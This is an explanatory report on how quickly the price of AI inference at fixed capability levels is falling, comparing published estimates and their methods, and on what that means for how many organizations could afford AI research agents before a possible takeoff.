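# Falling AI inference costs and the number of organizations able to run research agents

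## What the estimate is for and how it is built

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. It is a separate expense from training, the process that creates the model, and it recurs every time someone uses the model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of inference for a fixed standard of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year.

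That number matters for AI policy largely because AI is used to do research on AI itself. A few companies now run large numbers of AI agents that write code, launch experiments and check results for their researchers. Few other organizations could pay for this on the same scale. But if the price keeps falling, more organizations will be able to afford the same workload next year, and many more the year after. The estimate is an attempt to project how many could afford it, and when.

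### Paying for a model by the token

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They quote prices per million tokens, with one rate for input (the text a customer sends) and a higher one for output (the text the model generates). In November 2026 OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its mid-priced model, GPT-6.2 Sol, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

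Summarizing a 30,000-word report in 750 words costs 9 cents on Sol. The report is about 40,000 tokens, which cost 8 cents at Sol's input rate, and the summary is another 1,000 tokens, which cost one cent. The same job costs 36 cents on OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose input and output rates are both four times Sol's, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). It costs less than half a cent on GPT-6 Luna, a small model that launched at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

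A price for "AI" means little without a stated quality of work. Researchers fix the quality with benchmarks, which are standard scored tests such as GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. A capability level is a fixed score on a named benchmark, and its price is the cost of running the cheapest model that reaches that score. The annual price factor, *d*, is this year's price for a level divided by next year's. At *d* = 13, next year's price is one thirteenth of this year's.

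An agent's costs build up differently from those of a summary. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model issues a command, receives the result, and goes on to the next step, perhaps hundreds of times. Each step processes the whole history of the job again. Providers cache the intermediate results of that history and charge much less for text they have already processed, 10 cents per million tokens on Sol instead of $2. An agent with 200,000 tokens of history that takes another 100 steps processes 20 million tokens of old text, which cost $2 at the cached rate and would cost $40 at the full rate. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that these cache reads account for 96% to 99% of token spending when people use agents for coding. Cutting the cached rate can therefore remove most of an agent's cost, though it would barely change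 the cost in the summary example.

Who controls the model also matters. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer or the developer's partners operate, and customers use it over the internet on the developer's terms. The developer can raise the price, withdraw the model, or keep it for its own staff. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek makes open-weight models. According to Woolf, it released V4 Flash in April 2026 at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens.

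### Research agents and takeoff

A research agent carries out AI research tasks over hours with little supervision. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

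These agents still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, according to OpenAI's November update, agents finished 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the time at complex coding for inference systems. People still chose the problems. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Research agents therefore do not seem to have reached the point where they "first work well", meaning that they do most of the research by themselves, but they may be close to it.

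People worry about the stage after that, when agents that improve AI would be improving their own successors. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes how this could become a runaway feedback loop. The speedup would come mostly from having more researchers. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, 2026). Software can run in many copies at once, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and years of progress might then fit into months. People disagree about the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. They also disagree about whether takeoff would sustain itself without more chips, and Karthik Tadepalli's simulations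 in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* were almost evenly split on that question.

### The question, and what hangs on it

If research agents do reach that point, and only a few firms can run them in large numbers at first, will the price fall fast enough for hundreds of other organizations to do the same before the leaders are too far ahead to catch?

If it does not, one company or government might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sets a higher standard of enough advantage for "complete world domination". Whether a lead is decisive also depends on what rivals have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have brought world domination in the year 1000 but might not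 be enough today. The spread of research agents could therefore affect whether anyone gains such an advantage.

The speed of change also matters, for reasons raised in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90% if AI research capacity suddenly became the resource that counted, but a slow revaluation would not much matter. Another participant, diegocaleiro, thought dominance required less than this reasoning implies, because a project need not outproduce the world if it can outmatch,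 say, the armies of the northern hemisphere. This disagreement affects the estimate because the less it takes to dominate, the sooner the leaders are out of reach and the less time outsiders have to join.

A lead might also become permanent through the money it earns. RAND researchers modeled competing blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up. The blocs converged under some conditions, but under others the gap grew irreversibly, in some cases because wide deployment earned returns that paid for more investment. GovAI's paper on intelligence explosions similarly warns that modest leads in capability could become decisive and severely erode checks and balances within and between states and companies.

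A fast spread has its own dangers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect that as more actors become able to develop dangerous models, coordination among them gets harder, and accidents and misuse become more likely. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* examines this proposal. Pacing would be hard even with a handful of companies whose data centers are enormous and visible. It would be harder if 300 organizations could each run a large group of research agents, possibly on rented chips, because a regulator would first have to find them all.

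### The chain of quantities

The estimate has five inputs: the starting cost of the agents, the annual price factor, the distribution of budgets, the delay in access, and the speed of takeoff.

The starting cost, *C*₀, is what a year's use of the whole group of agents costs at the outset. Dividing it by the annual price factor once for each year that passes gives the cost after *t* years:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *d*^*t*

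The distribution of budgets turns that cost into a count of organizations. There are few very large budgets and many smaller ones, so the number of organizations able to pay rises as the cost falls. How quickly it rises is the budget exponent, *α*. At *α* = 1, a tenth of the price means ten times as many organizations. If *N*₀ of them can pay at the start, the number after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × *d*^(*αt*)

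and, solving for time, the wait until *N* of them can pay is

*t* = ln(*N*/*N*₀) / (*α* ln *d*)

In an invented example, five organizations can pay today and the target is 500, a 100-fold increase. With *α* = 1, the wait is 1.8 years at *d* = 13 and 2.9 years at *d* = 5. With *α* = 0.5, both waits double, to 3.6 and 5.7 years. Halving the budget exponent thus delays the spread more than slowing the price decline from 13-fold to 5-fold, which is a good reason to distrust any forecast that derives a date from the price trend alone.

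An organization with enough money may still be unable to get access to a suitable model. A developer may keep its best agents in-house or sell them only to selected customers, leaving everyone else to wait for a general release or an open-weight model of the same standard. The effect of this delay, *L*, depends on when the price starts to fall. If it starts falling at the beginning of the delay, outsiders join at *t* or *L*, whichever is later. If it starts falling only once outsiders can buy, they join at *t* + *L*. With *t* at 1.8 years and a nine-month delay, the joining time is between 1.8 and about 2.5 years.

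The next step is to compare the joining time with *T*, the time from when the agents first work well to when followers can no longer catch up. If outsiders join in less time than *T*, the spread has outpaced takeoff. *T* is by far the hardest quantity to estimate, since nobody has yet observed a takeoff.

The comparison is limited because *C*(*t*) follows agents of a fixed standard, while the leaders will keep advancing. Pilz and colleagues, writing about the cost of training, distinguish an access effect (a given level of performance costs less, so more actors reach it) from a performance effect (a given amount of money buys more performance, for the leaders as well). The same distinction applies to running agents. At *d* = 13, a firm that can afford one large group of agents this year can afford 13 such groups next year for the same money, or a smaller number of better ones. Outsiders who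 can then afford one group have reached the point where the leaders started. Pilz and colleagues add that the leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling, as in recognizing handwritten digits, but AI research has no obvious ceiling.

The example fleet represents the AI use of 1,000 researchers at the median rate for October 2026. That rate comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). At list prices, the fleet costs about $600 million a year.

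At *d* = 13, the same fleet would cost $46 million after one year and $3.6 million after two; at *d* = 5, it would cost $120 million and then $24 million. The fleet is held fixed to compare costs over time, so it soon stops reflecting OpenAI's actual use of agents. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. The fleet also consists of today's agents, which still need a good deal of steering. More autonomous agents might cost more or less to run.

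### Three answers

One answer is that research agents spread faster than takeoff proceeds, because prices keep falling and AI improves slowly enough for outsiders to follow. This would fit the doubts about runaway self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). The opposite answer is that takeoff is faster than the spread. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines a fictional front-runner with a lead of three to nine months, and a lead like that could be enough if takeoff is over within a year. Or price may not be what keeps others out, because cheap tokens do not buy unreleased models, scarce chips or a head start in building research workflows. Mink, in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern*, sees early access to their own models as giving the leading labs that head start.

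## Measuring how fast the price of a fixed capability falls

To measure the annual price factor *d* for a score such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, an analyst multiplies the tokens used by each model that reaches the score by their price. The analyst then keeps only the cheapest model available at each date, because a buyer who needs only that score would choose it. The slope of an exponential curve fitted to the remaining prices gives *d*.

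Every step involves a choice, and the choices matter a great deal. Researchers have published rates from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year.

### Six prices for one score

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks. They took these scores from well-known models. One was the 33% that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored on GPQA Diamond in March 2023, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The cheapest model at or above that score changed five times in 21 months.

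| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Between the first row and the last, the price fell 313-fold, or about 27-fold a year. The fitted curve falls faster, at 40-fold a year, because it is fitted to all six prices. It starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at 8 cents, below Phi 4's. Almost all of the fall came in the first 14 months, so a measurement starting in May 2024 would have shown the price barely moving.

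Across all the levels, Cottier and colleagues found price declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The slowest decline was in the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which fell from $2.00 to 7 cents in 19 months. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell at a rate close to 900-fold a year. That annual rate is extrapolated from only four prices over seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents in December. The researchers warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not persist.

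### When a cheap token buys an expensive answer

These figures are prices per token, which are a good guide to the cost of an answer when models use similar numbers of tokens to produce one. Reasoning models use many more, because they write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and providers bill it as output. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for 1 cent. If a reasoning model costs $2 per million but generates 20,000 tokens to answer the same question, the answer costs 4 cents, four times as much even though the price per token is five times lower.

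A reasoning model's cost per question also depends on how long it runs. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, points out that these models generally score higher the longer they run. The cost of a capability level is therefore the cost at the cheapest setting that reaches it.

The distortion was probably small in the 2025 data. Epoch's researchers found that the cost of running the benchmarks had fallen about as fast as the price per token, according to a passage quoted on the blog Simian Words. But OpenAI's first reasoning model came out in September 2024, close to the end of their data, so counting the tokens is much safer for later periods.

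### A regression over many scores

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used, as recorded by Epoch, by the lowest price on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. The prices date from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond; a practice version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software projects.

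Following one score at a time leaves few prices per series, as the 900-fold case shows. Gundlach and colleagues used all the scores at once and let a regression adjust for the differences between them:

log(*P*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ logit(*S*) + *β*₂*t* + *ε*

Here *P* is the cost of running the benchmark on a model, *S* is the model's score as a fraction, *t* is time in years, and *ε* is the variation the regression doesn't explain. The logit of a score is ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)). It is 0 at a score of 50%, 1.1 at 75%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so going from 90% to 99% raises the logit about twice as much as going from 50% to 75%. The logit suits benchmarks because scores cannot exceed 100%, and each further point tends to take more computing as scores approach that limit.

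The coefficient *β*₂ is the yearly change in log price for models with the same score, and the annual price factor is *d* = e^(−*β*₂). For example, a *β*₂ of −1.67 means the price falls 5.3-fold a year.

Before fitting the regression, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. This is the regression equivalent of keeping only the cheapest model. On GPQA Diamond, the filter cut the sample from 135 observations to 53 and raised the estimated price decline from 3.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. They justify it by arguing that a cost-conscious buyer would ignore the dropped models, whose developers may have been aiming for speed or for skills the benchmark does not test.

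With the filter, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold on the AIME questions, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it rests on only 13 observations and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the SWE-bench data are compatible with no decline.

Gundlach and colleagues also split the GPQA results into bands by score. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. In the 40% to 60% band, the price dropped suddenly, so no steady trend fits it well.

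They then repeated the regression on open-weight models alone. Competition among the companies that host these models should keep prices close to the cost of running them. The decline was 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Part of that comes from cheaper chips, since the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year. Without that effect, the declines are 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms.

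### New levels get cheaper fastest

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report, estimates a faster average decline. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given score has fallen by an estimated 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. In their summary of the report, Roodman and Bye give annual declines of 7-fold to 10-fold for game puzzles and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics.

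The cost of a given capability level falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. At first the cost falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology eliminate it.

In the older Epoch data, for example, the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 20 cents in December 2023, or about 17-fold a year. Over the next ten months it fell to 7 cents, or 3.5-fold a year. The same slowdown may well explain the gap between the score bands of Gundlach and colleagues, because the highest scores on a benchmark are usually the newest. Today's research agents are new too, so their price may fall quickly at first.

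Because the decline is slowing, a constant 13-fold annual rate is a tolerable shortcut for forecasts of two or three years but a poor one for anything much longer. If the annual rate slides steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the price falls about 350-fold in that time, compared with 169-fold at the constant rate. If the rate then stays at 4.7-fold, the constant-rate forecast drops below the resulting price during the third year and is a tenth of it after five years.

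Roodman and Bye give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. Reaching that score cost $0.30 a question on January 31, 2025. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question. They calculate a 725-fold drop, which is about 80-fold a year and far above their average of 13-fold a year. Prices fall faster when a level is new, which explains some of the difference, but the steady slowdown just described would have produced a drop of only about 140-fold in 18 months. The price drop is real but unusually large, so it is a poor guide to how fast the price of the next level will fall.

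The starting price is probably o3-mini's, although Roodman and Bye attribute it to o3. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on that January date and the full o3 in April, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows o3-mini entering the market data in February 2025. If the price were the full o3's, the same drop would have taken about 15 months and the annual rate of decline would be even higher.

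An average rate of decline also doesn't show how unevenly prices can fall. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. An organization waiting to afford a particular capability could see its price barely move for a year and then be able to buy it within weeks.

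### Why the results are so far apart

Some of the fastest price declines come from coding benchmarks. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, the cost of a given accuracy has halved about every two months, or 64-fold a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis's cost per task and puts the price of a given level of performance at about a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier. The cost of running the tests in Artificial Analysis's index of model ability has fallen about 73-fold a year, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI.

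At the other extreme, Zhu finds that prices fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, which is a *d* of 1.7. Zhu built a hedonic index, a tool that economists developed for products whose quality changes quickly, such as computers. The index uses 21,024 list prices and a single capability scale that Zhu estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. A regression of price on capability, with a separate term for each month, gives the change in price at constant capability. The estimate of *d* ranges from 1.4 to 2.4, depending on how Zhu handles errors in the scale and whether some suspect benchmarks are included.

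| Study or data | Period | Price measured | Annual price factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | 2021 to early 2025 | per token, cheapest model | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | per benchmark run, cheapest models | 5.3 (GPQA Diamond), 11.7 (AIME), 4.7 (SWE-bench Verified) |
| Roodman | 2023 to mid-2026 | per question, cheapest model | 13 |
| WeirdML | not a fixed window | per coding task, cheapest model | about 64 |
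| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | per token, all models on sale | 1.7 |

Much of the gap between Zhu's estimate and the others comes from which buyer's prices they track. The average list price in Zhu's data rose slightly, so the whole measured decline comes from better models selling at similar prices. The size of that decline depends on how much extra the market charges for a better model. This premium is modest, at about 75% for one standard deviation of capability. A buyer who looks for the cheapest adequate model can save far more than this, because some strong models are very cheap. That buyer's prices are the right ones to use for estimating when an organization could first afford a fleet of agents.

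This does not fully refute Zhu's result. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed capability, which is close to what Epoch did, and found that it fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3 for those above the 75th percentile. These capability levels were not new in January 2025, so the age effect would predict a slow decline. Zhu's figures also use prices per token, so they leave out any saving from models that need fewer tokens to finish a task. Epoch's method would include that saving, because it uses the cheapest way to reach a score across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

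Zhu also priced completed tasks to try to settle the matter, but Artificial Analysis had measured token use only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The resulting estimates did not show whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. Zhu therefore says the estimates cannot be used to test Epoch's 13-fold figure.

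The measured rate also depends on the period. Half of the decline in Zhu's main index came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Gundlach and colleagues give their later starting date as one reason their rates are lower than those of Cottier and colleagues, whose data include the first years of a new market. Gundlach and colleagues also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and they counted tokens.

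When the data are scattered and cover a short period, the choice of fitting method can affect the estimated rate more than anything else. Ordinary regression treats the dates as exact and the costs as noisy. Treating the costs as exact and the dates as noisy gives a steeper line through the same points. On Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing in several programming languages, ordinary regression gives a halving time of 2.4 months and the swapped version gives 1.03 months, which amount to 31-fold and 3,200-fold declines a year. When a published annual rate is in the hundreds or thousands, it is worth checking how many months of data it rests on.

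### Objections to benchmark prices

Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, asked how much of the decline is due to subsidies from investors. AI companies have run large losses, and a price can fall because the seller absorbs more of the cost. But a subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs only if it covers a growing share of them. A company that always charges half its costs will show the same annual percentage decline as one that has the same costs and charges them in full.

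For subsidies to turn a 5-fold annual decline in cost into a measured 13-fold decline in price, the share of costs that customers pay would have to shrink 2.6-fold every year. Customers who paid the full cost at the start would be paying 15% of the current cost two years later. That could happen with one product during a price war, but it is hard to believe that it could last long across a whole market.

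Prices of open-weight models are better evidence of falling costs than prices of closed models, because companies that host open-weight models have less reason to sell at a loss when customers can switch to another host of the identical model. Open-weight prices fell more than 4-fold a year in the filtered samples of Gundlach and colleagues. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, which analyzed MMLU scores, also found declines among open models, though they were smaller and more even than in the market as a whole. So subsidies don't explain most of the decline. Closed-model prices fell faster, and some of the difference may come from subsidies or shrinking profit margins, neither of which can continue indefinitely.

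Another worry is contamination. Benchmark questions leak into training data, and a model that has seen them can score above its real ability. Of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test, six behaved differently for models released in different years, even after allowing for the models' general capability. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between older and newer models.

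When Zhu removed the six benchmarks, the models' ranking hardly changed, but the decline shrank by more than half in log terms in two of the three versions of the analysis. In the third, which Zhu had planned in advance, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance. The result does not apply directly to Epoch's figure, because it depends on the premium the market charges for capability, which the cheapest-model method does not use.

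Contamination would distort the cheapest-model method differently, by letting a cheap model reach the threshold too early. Suppose a series shows a 13-fold annual decline over 18 months, but without contamination its last model would have needed another six months to reach the score. The true decline is then about 7-fold a year. The error shrinks as the series gets longer, provided the early models were uncontaminated and the head start does not keep growing. This is a good reason to prefer long series and to be suspicious when a small model on an old benchmark supplies the final drop.

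Even when no test material has leaked, a small model can match a larger one on the test and still be worse at nearly everything else. In the GPT-4o price series that fell almost 900-fold a year, the last drop, from $2.19 to 12 cents, was due entirely to Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored exactly the required 53%. Zhu found a rank correlation of only 0.1 between models' results on individual chess puzzles and their general capability. The falling price of a chess score may therefore be a poor guide to the price of other capabilities.

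One remedy is to require the cheap model to match on several benchmarks. In the data of Cottier and colleagues, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 cost 13 cents per million tokens. The cheapest that matched it on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU was Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19, or 17 times as much. By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched GPT-4 on both for 18 cents. Requiring a match on both lowers the fitted decline from 40-fold to about 16-fold a year. At least in this case, brittleness made the price seem to fall much faster than it did, but most of the decline remained under the stricter standard.

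For research agents, the most important objection is that few of the benchmarks involve agents. Mira, another commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary, argued that open-ended work also requires retries, supporting software, checks and a person to approve the result. Mira expected the cost of all this to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Epoch's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science questions and games. WeirdML and Aider Polyglot are closer to an AI researcher's work, and their costs have fallen quickly, but their tasks are far shorter than those companies now give research agents.

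SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark closest to agent work, but its evidence is the weakest. The sample is tiny, and Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for cached text, which makes up a significant part of the cost on that benchmark, so they applied current cache prices to earlier dates. If providers have been cutting cache prices, the estimate understates the decline. None of these studies has tracked the price of a research task that takes an agent hours. The cost per completed task, which also depends on how often the agent fails, needs separate treatment.

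### Low, middle and high values

The later steps use 3.2 as the low value of *d*. This is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the decline for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond after removing the effect of cheaper chips. It is roughly the decline that would continue if chip prices stopped falling and sellers had no profit margin left to cut. The estimate is cautious, but it is not the worst case, since its 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8. Zhu's estimate of 1.7 is lower, but it tracks the price per token across the whole market, not the cost of the cheapest adequate agents, which is what matters here.

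The middle value is 5 because several estimates are close to it. Gundlach and colleagues found 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.6 and 4.7 for open-weight models. Roodman and Bye's rate for levels that are two years old is also 4.7. These estimates share some data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Another reason to use 5 is that it doesn't depend on the premium sellers can charge when a level is new.

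The high value is 13-fold a year, Epoch's average over five benchmarks. It uses the most recent data and measures the price per answer instead of per token. The cost of running today's agents could fall faster at first, because the price of a newly reached capability level initially falls around 75-fold a year. But that pace does not last, and nobody has yet shown it for long agentic work, so a higher constant rate would be hard to defend.

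If the price fell 3.2-fold a year, the example fleet would still cost $59 million a year after two years, more than twice as much as with a 5-fold annual fall and about 16 times as much as with a 13-fold one. At the 3.2-fold rate, with *α* at 1, the number of organizations able to pay would take four years to grow 100-fold.

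## Why the price falls and which savings outsiders share

The price of an answer is the number of tokens it takes, times the chip time per token, times the cost of that chip time, times the seller's markup. If the markup stays the same, halving the tokens, halving the chip time per token and making chip time a quarter cheaper would together cut the price 5.3-fold.

An organization waiting to afford a fleet of agents will share in only some of the savings on inference, depending on what causes them. Anyone can use a published technique. A price cut on a closed model helps only that model's customers, and the seller can reverse it. A developer that finds a cheaper way to run its models and keeps it secret can keep the entire saving.

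### Getting the same work from a smaller model

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition, so a smaller model needs less chip time. Making the smaller model good enough is the hard part. In distillation, a developer has a strong model solve many problems with its reasoning written out, discards the wrong solutions, and trains a smaller model to predict the remaining text token by token. The smaller model does not have to discover the reasoning by trial and error.

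DeepSeek tested this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of that size by trial and error, rewarding it for right answers, the model scored only 47.0%. The model trained on R1's examples trailed R1 by more in science, scoring 62.1% on GPQA Diamond compared with R1's 71.5%.

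The distilled model needs about a twentieth of R1's memory but almost as much arithmetic per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's later V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to *AgentX*, a study of agent workloads by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). It therefore needs about 98 billion operations per token, about a thirty-third as many as a "dense" model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for each token.

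The saving at equal quality is smaller than 33-fold, since a dense model of that size would probably perform better. Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight dense and mixture-of-experts models on GPQA Diamond. Dense models were the cheapest way to get low scores, but they stopped improving at around 60%, and mixture-of-experts models were the cheapest for much of the range above that. The mixture-of-experts models in the sample were often newer and had other improvements too, so the design may explain only part of their advantage.

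A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its parameters in memory, even the ones it is not using. Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, which take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia's GB200 chips have about 186 GB of memory each, so holding the model takes eleven chips at 16 bits, six at 8 bits and three at 4 bits. The hosting company Baseten notes in its handbook that halving the precision also generally doubles a chip's operations per second.

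Rounding the numbers loses information but has little effect on test scores. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, in *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (2024), ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models. They found no drop in scores with one 8-bit format, a drop of 1% to 3% with another, and similar results when they stored only the parameters at 4 bits. Those tests mostly involve short answers, whereas a research agent takes hundreds of steps. If rounding added a fatal mistake to one step in a thousand, a 300-step job would succeed 26% less often.

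### Getting more text from the same chip

A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token. The arithmetic for each token takes far less time than the fetching, so the chips spend most of this stage waiting for data.

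Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so fetching 500 GB of parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Doing this for each of the 1,000 answer tokens takes 0.87 seconds, whether the rack is serving a hundred users or several hundred.

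Batching shares each fetch among many users. With 100 users, a round of answers takes 0.92 seconds, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 870 users, a round takes 1.3 seconds, and the rack produces about 667,000 tokens a second. Each user waits about 40% longer, but the cost per token falls by a factor of six.

Beyond 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding more users only slows everyone down. With 25,000-token prompts, that point comes at about 130 users. Agents often have much longer histories than that, so they benefit less from batching.

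These speeds are theoretical. When Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 real test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, which brought the rack's output down to about 400,000 tokens a second. Hardware tests show the same tradeoff. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results from MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks, for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. Output rose from 804 tokens a second with five simultaneous requests to 48,929 with 1,536, while each user's speed dropped from 161 tokens a second to 32. For the slowest tenth of requests, the wait for the first token rose from at least 0.2 seconds to at least 9. Those delays would frustrate someone chatting with a model but may not matter much for an agent working overnight.

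Agents benefit more from key-value caching, the technique behind the low rates for text that a model has already processed. It stores the "keys" and "values", which are intermediate results that the model uses to relate each new token to everything before it. Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token, so an agent with a 200,000-token history takes up about 7 GB. Kimi compresses the stored results to save space, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic in that part of the model but greatly reduces memory traffic.

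Quilici and colleagues recorded 393 coding sessions at SemiAnalysis and replayed them on different chips. In the tests with DeepSeek V4, the median request contained 88,000 tokens and the median reply 413. If the cache holds 95% of a request that size, the chips process 4,400 tokens of new text instead of 88,000.

The saving is easy to lose when sessions land on chips that do not hold their history. In one setup for the MiniMax M3 model where this happened, the system found 29% of the text in its cache when it could have found 96%. With slightly more sessions running, that setup produced 40% less text than a simpler one on the same chips.

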